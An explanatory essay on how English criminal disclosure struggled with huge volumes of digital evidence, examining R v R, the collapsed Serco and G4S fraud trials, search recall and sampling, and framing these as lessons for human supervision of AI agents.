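# Human oversight under information overload: what collapsed disclosure trials show about supervising AI agents

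## How criminal disclosure works and what digital evidence did to it

Disclosure is the duty of prosecutors in England and Wales to give the defence any material from an investigation that might weaken the prosecution case or help the defendant. Somebody has to look through the files and notice that an email or bank record matters before anyone can hand it over. Since the 1990s those files have grown from boxes of paper into millions of digital documents, and judges, inspectors and official reviewers have recorded in some detail how the people responsible coped. These accounts bear on the general question of what happens to human checking when there is far more to check than people can read.

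Supervising AI agents raises the same question. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own, such as running commands or editing files, and it can act faster than the person responsible for it can examine what it does.

The duty to disclose grew out of wrongful convictions. Judith Ward went to prison in 1974 for terrorist murders, including the bombing of a coach on the M62 motorway. The prosecution had withheld important parts of the forensic evidence, and Ward served eighteen years before the appeal judges overturned the conviction. Parliament then made the duty statutory in the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996. The Act did not deal directly with digital material. People connected to the internet through dial-up modems at the time, as the barrister Jonathan Fisher KC recalls in the Home Office's independent review, *Disclosure in the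 Digital Age* (2025).

### From seizure to disclosure

The process starts with an investigator, usually a police officer, who must follow all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect, and must record and keep whatever may be relevant. The code of practice that accompanies the Act defines relevance widely: material is relevant if it appears to have "some bearing" on an offence, on a person under investigation or on the surrounding circumstances, unless it could have no impact on the case. Practitioners and judges told Fisher that officers afraid of missing something apply the test even more widely, so that almost everything in an investigation counts as relevant. Defence lawyers, rights groups and some investigators defended the wide test because it makes officers less likely to discard a document that would help the defendant. Both groups seem to be right,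 and this conflict causes much of the trouble with disclosure.

Relevant material that the prosecution does not rely on as evidence is called unused material. A disclosure officer examines it, lists it on a schedule and draws the prosecutor's attention to anything the defence may be entitled to see. A separate officer in charge directs the investigation and is responsible for record-keeping, though in a small case one person may do both jobs. Each item normally gets its own numbered entry, described in enough detail for the prosecutor to decide whether to open the document itself. Where that would be disproportionate, the code allows block listing, which groups many items under one entry by quantity and general title. The officer must still list and describe separately any item that might have to go to the defence, so someone has to find those items first. Sensitive material, such as information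 about informants, goes on a second schedule that the defence does not receive.

The prosecutor then applies the disclosure test in section 3 of the Act, which requires giving the defence any material that "might reasonably be considered capable of" undermining the prosecution's case or assisting the defendant's. "Might" and "capable of" make the test broad, because a document need not damage the case to qualify. "Reasonably" is supposed to make it objective. Neutral documents and those that would hurt the defendant fall outside the test, and the courts discourage prosecutors from handing them over because too much useless paper also obstructs a trial. Investigators told Fisher that two disclosure officers can easily reach opposite conclusions about the same item, so judgments can be inconsistent even when the file is small.

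After this first round, known as initial disclosure, the defence has the disclosable material and the non-sensitive schedule. In the Crown Court, which tries the more serious cases, the defendant must then serve a defence statement, normally within 28 days, setting out the nature of the defence and the facts in dispute. The disclosure officer reviews the material again in light of that statement, because a document that looked neutral may now matter. If the defendant has reasonable cause to believe that something is still missing, they can apply to the judge under section 8 of the Act. The prosecutor must keep disclosure under review until the case ends.

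The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), the government's response to Fisher, describes disclosure as "a shared process with distinct responsibilities". That is accurate, but the prosecutor and the defence mostly see what the disclosure officer shows them. Both rely on the officer's schedule, the prosecutor to decide what to inspect and the defence to decide what to ask for. If the officer never noticed an email, or included it in a block entry with an uninformative title, neither is likely to discover it. Defendants sometimes know that a document exists because they wrote or received it, but they are less likely to know about other people's correspondence.

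### Volume and cost

The largest files belong to the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes the biggest fraud and bribery cases in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. An average SFO case has around 5 million documents, and the largest has 48 million, according to the Home Office review. *Serious Fraud Office* (2024) gives the SFO's own rough estimate that disclosure takes 25% of its operational budget and 40% of its staff capacity. The report is by HM Crown Prosecution Service Inspectorate (HMCPSI), the independent body that inspects the SFO and the Crown Prosecution Service. HMCPSI brought its inspection forward after the SFO abandoned its prosecution over the security company G4S ten years in, with disclosure as a core reason. HMCPSI also pointed out that most SFO cases succeed.

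Nobody proposes simply reading everything, because it would take too long. At 60 documents an hour, a generous assumption that leaves no time for a second look or for notes, a reviewer would need about 83,000 hours to read the five million documents in the average SFO case. Fisher's review counts an officer's working year as 1,739 hours (47 weeks of 37 hours), so the average case would take 48 reviewer-years and the largest about 460. Doubling the reading speed would still leave 24 years of work in the average case. An agency could hire 48 people and finish in a year, but each would separately apply a test on which two officers can easily disagree.

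Describing documents for the disclosure schedules may take longer than reading them. In 2015 the City of London Police, the force for London's financial district, began to investigate a Ponzi-style investment scam (one that pays earlier investors with later investors' money) worth an estimated £70 million. A full-time member of staff and a deputy disclosure officer had to review almost 11,000 items and complete twelve sets of schedules, writing about ten lines on each item. The force signed off the final schedule in 2023, eight years after the investigation began. At 60 items an hour, one person could read 11,000 items in five weeks. The eight years and the five weeks are not directly comparable, because an investigation involves much more than disclosure, but Fisher attributes the delays in this one largely to the disclosure process. Ten lines on every document in an average SFO case would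 come to fifty million lines.

Despite all this writing, many schedules are poor. A joint inspection of 146 Crown Court cases in 2017 found almost a quarter of the schedules "wholly inadequate". That figure is old, but Fisher could find no later one. Block listing should have reduced the work, but Fisher thinks it has largely failed to, partly because the code is worded hesitantly. Under the code, listing every item "may be disproportionate", in which case officers "may" use blocks. Given such tentative wording, an officer who worries about later being accused of hiding something will keep describing items one by one.

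Ordinary cases have the same problem on a smaller scale. Police told a parliamentary committee that the average British home contains 7.4 digital devices, and in December 2022 inspectors counted 25,000 devices waiting for police forensic units to examine them.

### R v R: the result and not the method

In *The Crown v Michael Richards and others* (2015), the Court of Appeal decided whether the law requires the whole file to be read even when nobody can read it all. Lawyers usually call the case R v R, after the anonymised version of the judgment, *The Crown v R & Others* (2015). That version contained only extracts because nobody could report the full judgment until the trial had ended, according to *Case Roundup Crime February 2016* (2016), a digest from the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row.

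The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, suspected eight people of creating and selling a dishonest tax scheme. Wealthy investors joined partnerships that claimed to spend heavily on research connected with carbon credits. Each investor put in 20% of the money in cash and borrowed the rest from an offshore lender, and the resulting paper losses brought tax relief worth 160% of the cash. Prosecutors alleged that the loans existed only on paper and that the same money circulated between companies the defendants controlled. About £107 million of tax was at stake. The defendants replied that the scheme was lawful and the research real, and that they needed the documents to reconstruct the business and prove this. In July 2007 investigators searched 22 premises and took 85 computers and other devices holding about 7 terabytes of data.

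The prosecution first planned to run keyword searches on each device and then "dip sample" the results. Disclosure officers checked 10% of the matching files they had already reviewed and 1% of those they had not. At a hearing in June 2011, the trial judge, Sir Vivian Ramsey, said he could not see how anyone could apply the disclosure test without going through each document, but that if the prosecution did so, the trial would not start for five years. He therefore proposed a method from civil litigation, in which the defence would suggest keywords and the prosecution would hand over every matching file for the defence to review.

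The idea was sensible, but it went badly. The defendants offered 3,791 search terms, and the judge made them shorten the list. The final 232 terms still matched about 5.5 million files. Some of those files were confidential, legally protected exchanges between defendants and their lawyers, and copies kept turning up on other people's machines. The software separated emails from their attachments and corrupted some of the data about who had sent what and when. The prosecution changed platforms, brought in the accountancy firm Deloitte and missed deadlines, while the trial date moved from October 2011 to January 2016. In September 2014 the prosecution delivered a database of 3,288,563 files, and the defence's expert reported that searches of it gave unreliable and incomplete results. Ramsey substantially agreed. In May 2015 he ruled that the prosecution had still not given proper disclosure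 and the delay had made a fair trial impossible, so he stayed (halted) the case. Five years after the first charges, the defendants had not yet faced a formal indictment.

The Court of Appeal lifted the stay that December. It held that the prosecution had done enough for initial disclosure by September 2011 at the latest, about ten months before the 5.5 million files were handed over. Nearly all the later trouble therefore came from an exercise the Act had never required. Ramsey, meaning well, had given the defendants "the keys to the warehouse", the lawyers' phrase for letting the defence search everything the prosecution holds. The appeal judges stressed the order of the stages. Initial disclosure comes before the defence statement, when nobody yet knows exactly what is in dispute, so it cannot sensibly be exhaustive. Further searches can follow once the defendants have set out their case.

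They also disagreed about the delay. Delay justifies a stay only when it causes such serious prejudice that no fair trial can take place, and this case was about documents, which do not fade as memories do. The prosecution had been ineffective at times but had not acted in bad faith. The judges worried that if incompetence over disclosure were enough to end a case, defendants would have an incentive to create obstacles and wait for the prosecution to fail, though they added that these defendants had not done so. They were also irritated that the prosecution had gone along with Ramsey's plan for years and attacked it only on appeal.

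Later cases rely on a heading in the judgment: "The law is prescriptive of the result, not the method." Prosecutors must disclose what meets the test, but they may use search terms and samples to find it, and they need not read or individually list every one of several million emails. In a 2006 appeal, the judges had already refused to make the police trawl through "every word or byte" of seized computers, after an expert estimated that reading them would take a lifetime or more. R v R added conditions. The prosecution must plan its approach from the outset, explain what it is and is not doing, and invite the defence to comment. Ideally, it should give this explanation in a disclosure management document, a written account for the court and the defence of how it will search and review its material. It must keep a record of its search strategy instead of a record of every item. The judge may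 make orders, even at the first stage, if the approach is plainly inadequate.

Ramsey's original objection largely holds. A keyword hit shows that a document contains a word, but somebody still has to judge whether the document helps the defendant. A rule about results also requires a way to tell whether the prosecution has achieved them, and the evidence of failure would be in the unread files. The Court of Appeal answered that compliance means substantial compliance, that a search for perfection is "likely to be illusory", and that the later stages exist to catch what the first one misses. That may be good enough for a defendant who knows what to ask for, but the judges set no figure for how much a search may miss. The sampling they approved was also limited, because the officers drew their samples from files that the keywords had hit. The samples could reveal a document that the reviewers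 had overlooked among the hits, but not one that the keywords had failed to pick up.

In July 2026 the Home Office went further, agreeing to amend the code of practice to make clear that officers and prosecutors need not manually review every item and may use technology to find material that might meet the disclosure test. Besides keyword searches, the technology includes technology-assisted review, software that learns from human decisions on some documents and ranks the rest by likely relevance. Ministers insist that it will aid professional judgment, not replace it.

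### Recall, precision and prevalence

HM Crown Prosecution Service Inspectorate complained in 2024 of a common misconception that search terms are infallible. The systems used to search millions of documents "will never return all results", but people expect them to work like the search box in a word processor. Three measures help describe how complete and accurate a search is. In disclosure, prevalence is the share of all documents that meet the disclosure test. Recall is the share of the documents meeting the test that the search finds. Precision is the share of the documents selected that meet the test.

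Suppose 50 documents in a collection of 10,000 meet the test, a prevalence of 0.5%. A keyword search selects 200 documents, of which 40 meet the test. Recall is 80% (40 of 50) and precision is 20% (40 of 200). Low precision wastes reviewers' time on the 160 documents that don't meet the test, and low recall harms the defendant, who never learns about the ten the search missed. Adding search terms usually raises recall but lowers precision, and officers make the same trade-off when they treat nearly everything as relevant.

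Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure when prevalence is this low. A reviewer who rejected all 10,000 documents unread would be 99.5% accurate but have a recall of zero.

Reviewers learn their precision as they work, because they can count the irrelevant documents they open. They don't learn their recall this way, because the relevant documents they missed are among those they never opened. In the example, the ten missing documents are among 9,800 unopened ones, or one in every 980. Somebody could check by reading a random 500 of those, which would take about a day at a minute each. There is about a 59% chance that the sample would include none of the ten, and the prosecutor could then report in good faith that the check had found nothing.

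## The Serco trial of 2021

Before two former directors of the outsourcing company Serco went on trial for fraud, three reviewers opened a board minute that helped the defence, and all three recognised it as relevant. The defendants still did not have it when the trial began, and the prosecution collapsed in April 2021. The SFO then commissioned Brian Altman, a senior criminal barrister, to find out what had gone wrong. His review is mostly about how an organisation can lose a document after finding it.

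### The contracts and the charge

In 2004 the subsidiary Serco Limited won two government contracts to supply electronic tags for people on bail, and its own subsidiary, Serco Geografix, serviced the tags. If Serco Limited's profits rose above an agreed margin, it had to pay the excess to the government. The SFO began investigating in 2013. According to *The Serco episode concludes* (2021), by the law firm DLA Piper, the SFO alleged that fabricated invoices had cut Serco Limited's apparent profit by £500,000 a month. The Law Gazette reported an alleged loss to taxpayers of £12 million.

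Geografix settled in July 2019 through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a case against a company that accepts the facts and meets certain conditions. Geografix's conditions included a £19.2 million penalty. Under the agreed facts, two unnamed directors were to blame. They were Nicholas Woods, finance director from 2010 to 2012, and Simon Marshall, operations director from 2012 to 2013. The SFO prosecuted both for fraud. The two men argued that large companies commonly shift profits around a group in this way, and that Serco's senior managers had approved it.

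Records of what senior managers knew were therefore important. A minute showing that the directors' superiors knew about the arrangement easily met the disclosure test, because it would help the two men argue that they had not been dishonest, even though it would not prove that Serco had dealt fairly with the ministry.

### Four weeks in court

The trial opened at Southwark Crown Court on 30 March 2021, before Mrs Justice Tipples, and was due to last nine weeks. The disclosure problem emerged on 13 April, and the lawyers returned to court to discuss it on 15 April.

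Accounts differ on who found the problem. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO offers no evidence against Nicholas Woods and Simon Marshall* (2021) says a prosecution review of the disclosure process found it. Altman, in the Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), said the defence had noticed that it did not have the minute. Lisa Osofsky, then the SFO's director, similarly told the Public Accounts Committee in its *Oral evidence* (2022) that somebody asked for a document and the SFO realised it had never handed it over. The request probably came first and the wider review followed. If so, the SFO's own checks had missed the error until the defence pointed to it. The SFO had also withheld other disclosable documents, and there were more it had never searched for.

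The SFO handed over the minute and asked for an adjournment to repair the disclosure before a retrial. Osofsky told the Public Accounts Committee that the work would have taken three months. Tipples thought a retrial could be more than a year away, and she refused the adjournment on 26 April. By Osofsky's account, she refused because the defendants had already faced the charges for too long. She also told the jury that she had "real concerns in relation to the nature of the prosecution case". The SFO offered no evidence, and she directed the jury to acquit. The SFO paid £2.7 million in costs, which put it so far over budget that it had to ask Parliament for another £2.55 million.

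The disclosure failure stopped the trial, but the SFO might have lost anyway. It had failed in all three of its earlier attempts to convict individuals after a deferred prosecution agreement with their employer, once because the judge found too little evidence. The disclosure failure also didn't have to end the case. Osofsky said courts had previously given the SFO as long as a year to correct disclosure. If Tipples had been more confident in the prosecution and allowed the three months, the same mistakes might have caused only a delay, and perhaps nobody would have commissioned a review.

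### Three reviewers and one board minute

Osofsky said the SFO had gone through 1.9 million documents, while DLA Piper put the number at about 1.3 million. Even the larger figure is well under half the size of an average SFO case today. Reading 1.9 million documents at 60 an hour would take about 18 reviewer-years, but the investigation lasted more than seven years.

Teams of lawyers and disclosure officers divided the material between them. The teams included disclosure review counsel, who were outside lawyers the SFO hired to review documents in a system called Autonomy and mark them on a tagging panel. One tag meant that a document was relevant and another that it was potentially disclosable. Because officers treat almost everything in an investigation as relevant, the "relevant" tag did little to make a document stand out.

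The trial collapsed over a minute from the board of Serco's Home Affairs division. The files contained different versions of it in three places. Two reviewers tagged it as relevant but not as potentially disclosable, and later told Altman that they had not understood the second tag to be part of their job. Altman could not establish whether they were right. If they were, he told the Justice Committee, their training, guidance and communication had completely failed. The third and least experienced reviewer tagged the minute correctly, but she returned to it in April or May 2020 and removed the tag, a decision Altman called "simply inexplicable".

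The minute could still have been found at several later points. The first was the schedule, an Excel spreadsheet dated 31 July 2020, which listed the minute but described it too poorly for anyone to tell what it was, so the defence did not ask for it. If the minute had been tagged correctly, a prosecutor would have had a reason to open it whatever the spreadsheet called it. The defence could also have asked for it despite the tagging error if the description had been good.

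The defence had also given the SFO a hint on 9 November 2016, when Marshall's solicitors, Peters & Peters, wrote that they had "no doubt" the SFO would already have seen the board papers of several Serco divisions, and named the Home Affairs group. The firm later said that it had asked for such material early and repeatedly. Altman thought the letter expressed an interest rather than making a direct request, and he pointed out that it also said Marshall had nothing that might assist the SFO at that stage. That seems a fair reading of one letter, but a prosecutor does not need a formal request to follow up a hint this specific. The SFO's case controller had concentrated on the minutes of Serco Limited's main board, and he accepted that he had perhaps been wrong not to look more closely at the divisional ones.

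The last chance was quality assurance, in which somebody rechecks a portion of the reviewers' work. The SFO did none after 2019.

Three reviewers read the same minute, but two of them had made the same mistake about their job, and adding a fourth who shared it would have achieved nothing. If three reviewers each missed one disclosable document in five for unrelated reasons, all three would miss a given document only once in 125 times.

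### The causes Altman found

Altman conducted the review with another barrister, Rebecca Chalkley. The Law Gazette reported that it cost nearly £360,000. He found no sign that anyone had meant to hide the minute. He also concluded that the three reviewers' failures had nothing to do with their ability, their use of the software or their understanding of the legal tests. That leaves their instructions and their supervision as possible causes.

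Vamos, Duggin and Hyde (2022) report in *The SFO on trial; can it change its ways?* that Altman described an "embarrassment of internal disclosure guidance documents" and doubted that they gave reviewers much real help. (All three were writing for Peters & Peters, so they had an interest in the outcome.) With so many documents, an important message could easily get lost. Even with all this guidance, two reviewers got the wrong answer to one of the most basic questions they could have, whether to use the second tag, or at least a different answer from the one their supervisors assumed.

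*Distrust, bias and incompetence at the SFO* (de Jersey and Davies, 2022) reports that Altman also found that reviewers were overloaded with detail and lost sight of the real issues in the case. This is plausible for the case as a whole. A divisional board minute looks like routine paperwork unless the reader remembers that the defence depends on what senior managers knew, and someone who has spent months on invoices and emails may well forget that. Overload is a less convincing explanation for what happened to this minute. Two of the reviewers said they had not thought it was their job to mark it. If so, even a perfect grasp of the issues would not have helped. The third evidently did see its significance at first.

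The disclosure officer had experience as an SFO employee but had never done the job before he took it on in October 2017, four years into the investigation and eleven months after the letter from Marshall's solicitors. The case controller told Altman that people who had done the job once were reluctant to do it again, so the SFO chose from whoever was available. The officer was meant to learn on the job with training and support, which Altman called "wrongheaded" in a case of this size. The officer complained that colleagues marginalised and undermined him. Altman did not decide whether that was true, but thought that if it was, it suggested the officer lacked authority.

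His superiors knew there was a problem. By late 2019 the team was struggling with disclosure and brought in an experienced deputy. In January 2020, and again when he left that March, the deputy emailed instructions about next steps and quality assurance. He also met the case controller and warned that the case would go backwards unless someone dealt with the disclosure officer's difficulties. The controller took him seriously and brought in another lawyer, who turned out to lack the necessary skills. The team had also lost a very experienced disclosure lawyer, and a detailed handover note from another departing colleague had not worked.

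The third reviewer removed the correct tag within about two months of the deputy's departure. Britain was then in its first Covid lockdown, and Linklaters' *A sobering read. What next for the SFO?* notes that the SFO had no facilities for audio or video calls with staff. A reviewer with doubts about a document would have had more trouble than usual getting advice. There is no evidence that these circumstances explain what she did, although the timing is suggestive.

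Altman called the lack of quality assurance after 2019 "a serious systemic failure". De Jersey and Davies go further and say that continued checks would have ensured that the SFO caught the most pertinent documents. That depends on the kind of check. A discard sample, meaning a random sample of the documents a filter set aside, could not have caught the minute if it was drawn from what the search left out, because the search had found the minute. If the reviewers had judged 100,000 relevant documents not disclosable and a supervisor had reread a random 1,000 of them, the chance of including any of the three versions of the minute would have been about 3%.

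Counting each reviewer's tags might have worked better, and it would have taken much less work because a supervisor could have done it without opening any documents. If two reviewers believed that the second tag was not their job, and acted on that belief throughout, they would have applied it rarely or never, and the counts would have shown this. The third reviewer's error was harder to spot in bulk. The system must have kept some record of it, since Altman could date it to within two months, but nobody seems to have been looking at removed tags.

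The SFO had a formal system for monitoring the outside lawyers' performance. When Sara Lawson became general counsel in May 2019, she insisted that teams complete the overdue monitoring forms. On the Serco case, the disclosure officer created several forms and backdated them. Some boxes were empty and others contained repeated text. Altman heard that backdating was endemic in the SFO, and he dismissed the forms as "a valueless exercise". Lawson's instruction was reasonable, but it produced records of supervision that had not taken place, which might have reassured someone who only counted the forms.

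Altman thought the reviewers' pay was unreasonably low for the work. Low pay could lead to mistakes by driving away experienced people. HMCPSI's *Follow-up inspection of the Serious Fraud Office* (2023) later found that the SFO could fill these posts, but often with lawyers who had only just qualified. But low pay is hard to blame for the missing minute, because the least experienced reviewer was the only one who tagged it correctly, though only briefly. Vamos and colleagues do not list pay among the factors that Altman held responsible for the collapse. They put low morale, staff turnover, the small number of reviewers and the time pressure on some of them in a separate group of systemic problems that may not have contributed.

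This uncertainty is hard to avoid in a review of one failure. Altman could question the people involved and reconstruct how the minute was lost, which was enough to rule out some explanations, such as a bad keyword search or deliberate concealment. He had much less basis for saying which background conditions mattered. Poor pay and backdated forms were common across the SFO, yet most of its cases did not collapse. To learn whether these conditions made failure more likely, he would have needed to examine cases that went well, but he told the Justice Committee that he had looked only at this one. He acknowledged that nobody knows whether accurate forms would have made a difference. He also had the advantage of knowing which document to look for. One lost minute can't show how often reviewers lose documents, but experiments can measure that when the right answers are known in advance.

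When MPs pressed him on what was decisive, Altman said "the resource issue is the fundamental problem". One of them, James Daly, replied that every panel he had heard from blamed resources, and that some of the SFO's basic procedures were unacceptable. Altman explained that by resources he meant people as well as money, and gave the choice of disclosure officer as an example, so his view was close to Daly's. Eight months earlier, Osofsky had told the Public Accounts Committee that she did not think the failure was systemic, and had emphasised the volume of documents and disclosure rules from "an analogue day". Altman thought the rules were good. The facts mostly support Altman, because the minute was never lost among unread files.

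### The 18 recommendations

The Serious Fraud Office's *Implementation Update* (2022) reproduces all 18 of Altman's recommendations. Seven are about staffing and training. They include better pay for reviewers, more staff for the units that process evidence, incentives to become a disclosure officer, and a rule that only people with enough training and experience get that job. Two more call for investment in technology for document review and remote working.

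Three of the recommendations deal with standard methods and quality assurance. The most important is probably the eighth, which calls for regular audits of active cases at key milestones by someone experienced in disclosure and independent of the case. That person would not have needed the disclosure officer's cooperation to discover that the team had stopped checking its work.

Another three recommendations are about monitoring the outside lawyers. Altman wanted the SFO to enforce its existing reviews of their performance and to record how much each reviewer had done and how accurately. He also asked it to consider making the disclosure officer directly responsible for monitoring reviewers, with the case controller responsible overall. This is a little surprising, because the disclosure officer had backdated the forms. Measuring accuracy also requires someone to reread a share of each reviewer's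 documents, and with so few disclosable documents, recall would be a more useful measure than accuracy.

One recommendation is that the SFO simplify the guidance, make it practical, number each version, and have reviewers certify that they have read and understood it. Fewer and clearer documents might well have prevented the confusion over tags, but the certificates probably would not have, because the two reviewers who misunderstood their role did not realise it and would presumably have signed in good faith.

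The remaining two concern the court and the defence. Altman wanted the disclosure management document to be accurate and up to date, and he wanted the SFO to work with the defence to identify the real issues, so that reviewers would know what to look for. He told the Justice Committee that he had "some sympathy" with opening the warehouse door to the defence. This might well have worked in the Serco case, since Marshall's solicitors had named the right board in 2016, but it had gone badly in R v R. Sir David Calvert-Smith, a retired judge who had reviewed another failed SFO case and gave evidence alongside Altman, recalled trying an open-door policy as a young barrister in a terrorism case. The judge berated him for wasting the court's time. Altman thought any such change was some way off, and that involving the defence much earlier might help in the meantime.

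## The G4S and Balli prosecutions compared

Altman studied a single failure, so he could not tell which of the SFO's bad habits had mattered most. HMCPSI's 2024 inspection had a slight advantage because it examined a successful prosecution alongside one that collapsed. The failed case was against three former executives of the security company G4S. The successful one was against people who ran the Balli companies, which traded in steel and other commodities. Both were fraud cases with millions of documents and trial dates in 2022.

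The inspectors picked the most recently finished case of each kind, although the Attorney General had also asked them to look at G4S. For each case, two legal inspectors and an outside barrister spent ten weeks reviewing the files, which they followed from when the SFO took on the case until it ended. They then interviewed the team members who still worked at the SFO and any of the case's barristers who were willing to talk. Different people reviewed each case, so some of the differences between the two accounts could come from the reviewers.

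### G4S from 2013 to 2023

G4S, like Serco, supplied electronic tags to the Ministry of Justice. In July 2013 the justice secretary referred both companies to the SFO over suspected overcharging, and the SFO began investigating G4S that October. At first one team handled both companies. It kept its working documents for both on the same drive and gave Serco priority. According to HMCPSI, the SFO eventually concluded that G4S had not dishonestly overcharged. It still alleged that G4S had given the ministry false information about its costs, hiding its true profits and so discouraging the ministry from trying to pay less.

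In July 2020 the G4S subsidiary that ran the contracts accepted responsibility for three fraud offences and agreed to a £38.5 million penalty under a deferred prosecution agreement, the kind of settlement Serco Geografix had made a year earlier. The SFO then charged three former executives with seven counts of fraud. HMCPSI dates the charges to 10 July, but the SFO's *G4S* case page gives 8 September. The later date is probably right, since the SFO announced the settlement on 10 July. The three men pleaded not guilty. They maintained that the SFO had misunderstood highly complex financial documents, according to the barristers' chambers QEB Hollis Whiteman in *Defendants acquitted in SFO prosecution of former G4S executives*.

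The court fixed the trial for 10 January 2022. The SFO made its initial disclosure on 26 January 2021, the day it was due. The next few months were fairly quiet, and for part of them the SFO moved core members of the team to another investigation. The defence statements arrived around 1 June, six weeks late, with many disclosure requests and many new search terms. Running the new searches and reviewing the results would add nearly a year to the work. In October the court agreed to move the trial to 9 January 2023 and ordered the SFO to finish disclosure by 8 September 2022.

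By January 2022 the SFO had decided it could not meet this deadline alone, and in April it brought in Anexsys, a specialist document review company. The SFO also paused most of the division's other cases and moved their staff to G4S. It disclosed thousands of documents over the following months but still missed the September deadline. Meanwhile, it had discovered that its searches had missed documents because of punctuation, and on 20 September the judge ordered it to rerun most of the searches.

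The team continued to believe it would be ready in January. At a hearing on 14 and 15 December it admitted that it would not. That month it had found more than 4,000 documents that it had forgotten to collect from quarantine, where the SFO keeps possible exchanges between lawyers and their clients until an independent barrister has checked them. It had also accepted that the defendants should have received some of the documents about the company's settlement.

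On 10 March 2023, the SFO offered no evidence, and the court acquitted all three men. A hearing ten days later had been due to decide whether to postpone the trial again or halt the case for good. The SFO's barrister told the judge that there was still a realistic prospect of convicting each of them, according to the news report *UK's SFO drops prosecution of three former G4S executives*. But the disclosure work would have taken many more months, and by the time of any trial the defendants would have been under investigation or prosecution for more than ten years. The SFO set aside £6 million for possible legal costs (Crosby, 2023, *SFO Banks £6M As Bill For G4S Collapse Looms*). A lawyer quoted in City A.M.'s *SFO under fire for ‘huge mistakes’ and wasting millions of taxpayers’ cash* accused the SFO of breaching more than 60 court orders, though the inspectors give no count of their own.

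### The full stop

Searches in Autonomy, the SFO's document review system, missed a word if certain punctuation marks, including full stops and colons, came directly after it. To find the word, the person searching had to type the mark as well or add a wildcard (a symbol that stands for any character). Houssemayne du Boulay, a solicitor for one of the G4S defendants, wrote in the Law Gazette in 2026 that a search for "bribe" would not find a document that contained only the sentence "I have paid a bribe." He added that the SFO had chosen this set-up in 2009, and that he had never seen another system configured that way.

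According to a press report summarised by his law firm, Hickman & Rose (2024), a search for a person's name also failed to find it in an email address or at the end of a sentence.

The fault probably made the search more likely to miss short documents than long ones. Suppose one in ten uses of a word comes just before one of these marks, independently of the others. The search would then have a 10% chance of missing a document that contains the word once, but only a 0.1% chance of missing one that contains it three times. A long report on a subject would nearly always turn up, while an email that mentioned it in passing might not. Repetition doesn't help with email addresses, because they have the same punctuation every time. If a name appears fifty times in a long email exchange but always as part of an address, the search misses every instance.

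The SFO's internal guidance explained the rule. HMCPSI concluded that some people on the case who needed to know the rule did not, and that those who knew it had not realised how much it could matter. Nobody challenged the search terms when the team wrote them in 2020. This resembles the Serco case, where the SFO had plenty of guidance but two reviewers still misunderstood their job.

The searches ran in this form until the middle of 2022. Such a fault can go unnoticed because the search may still return thousands of documents, and people busy reading them have little reason to suspect that others are missing. But somebody could have checked in a few minutes by searching for "bribe" and then for "bribe." and comparing the results.

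Sampling the discarded documents would also have worked, and much better than it usually does. Any document that plainly contained a search term, and so should have come up in the search, would have exposed the problem. The checker would not have needed to find one of the rare documents that help the defence. If one in 200 of the discarded documents plainly contained a search term, a random sample of 500 would have had a 92% chance of including at least one such document.

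The defence could not easily have spotted the fault either. The SFO had listed its search terms in the disclosure management document and invited the defendants to suggest more, but Houssemayne du Boulay says nobody told the defendants about the punctuation rule. Even if they had promptly suggested good terms, the SFO would presumably have left the full stops out of those too.

G4S was not the only case affected. In a letter to defendants, later quoted in a freedom-of-information request, the SFO admitted that the teams in "two unrelated SFO cases" had not known about the rule. It then reviewed at least 66 old cases and reported finding nothing that cast doubt on a conviction. Houssemayne du Boulay objects that it is unclear in how many of them the SFO ran the searches again. The objection is a good one, because rereading the old results would not reveal documents that the old searches had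 missed.

Houssemayne du Boulay had an interest in criticising the SFO, but on the main point he agrees with HMCPSI's inspectors, who found that Autonomy had worked as designed. He wrote that "the software was never the problem". The SFO has since replaced Autonomy with a system that turned out to have a fault of its own. Houssemayne du Boulay doubts that replacing software helps much if people do not check what it has done. In another of his cases, the SFO discovered in late 2025 that Autonomy had failed to open some container files, such as zipped folders, and that nobody had gone back to them for years. The containers held about 600,000 files. The SFO could not be ready for trial and dropped that case too.

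### Two lines for the SFO's own files

An investigator's own working documents can be relevant, so the SFO has to list them for the defence along with everything it has seized. In 2019 the G4S team planned to sort its emails into five categories, state how many there were in each, outline their contents, and describe anything disclosable separately. But the schedule it produced in January 2021 had only two entries, the case drive (with a list of its subfolders) and the team's shared inbox. The team marked both as containing nothing disclosable.

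HMCPSI found it hard to understand how the team could have known this, and the SFO later gave the defence a considerable amount of material from the drive. The inspectors think the team had run out of time. Staff knew they would have to list the drive properly and started several times, but more urgent work always came up. The drive also kept growing as they worked on the case, so the job was bigger each time they came back to it.

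The documents about the company's settlement were on this drive, and some of them could have helped the three executives. The SFO listed them in January 2022 but did not disclose them until that December, and nobody could explain why. The team was supposed to log its disclosure decisions, but it made no entries in 2021, the year it served initial disclosure and first responded to the defence statements. Some of the people who might have remembered were no longer available. The SFO's handbook did not cover settlement documents, so perhaps nobody had thought about them.

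The team had also kept its initial searches narrow, treating some subjects as irrelevant, such as G4S's bid for a later tagging contract. The schedules grew from 27,350 documents at initial disclosure to more than 62,000 by the end. The inspectors called the narrow start "perfectly legitimate", and it fits the Court of Appeal's view in R v R that initial disclosure need not be exhaustive. But the team was bound to face the work it had put off once the defence statements arrived. Many of the requests were predictable, yet the team does not seem to have planned for them.

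### Turnover and good news

The G4S case had five case controllers and ten appointments of disclosure officers, five of them after the charges. The inspectors elsewhere count six different officers in three years, so some people may have held the post more than once. Each newcomer needed weeks or months to learn the case. Some departures were nobody's fault; one controller, for example, became seriously ill. Others reflected how unpopular the work was. Staff called the disclosure officer's job "very lonely" and bad for promotion. Towards the end, an experienced officer took it on only in return for a temporary promotion and a different manager.

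The SFO also lost 17 document reviewers from the case between August and October 2022, just when the final deadline fell. In November the case controller asked for permission to reclassify the remaining reviewers as senior reviewers so that he could pay them more.

After the Serco trial collapsed, the case became one of the SFO's highest priorities, and senior managers received monthly progress reports on it throughout 2022. HMCPSI thought these reports were too optimistic. The team was so intent on finishing that it did not consider what would happen if some of the work, such as listing the case drive, was still unfinished in September. The case controller reported directly to the SFO's most senior lawyer, but they discussed staffing, risks and whether the case would be ready. All the information came from the case team, and the outside barristers did not warn senior managers either.

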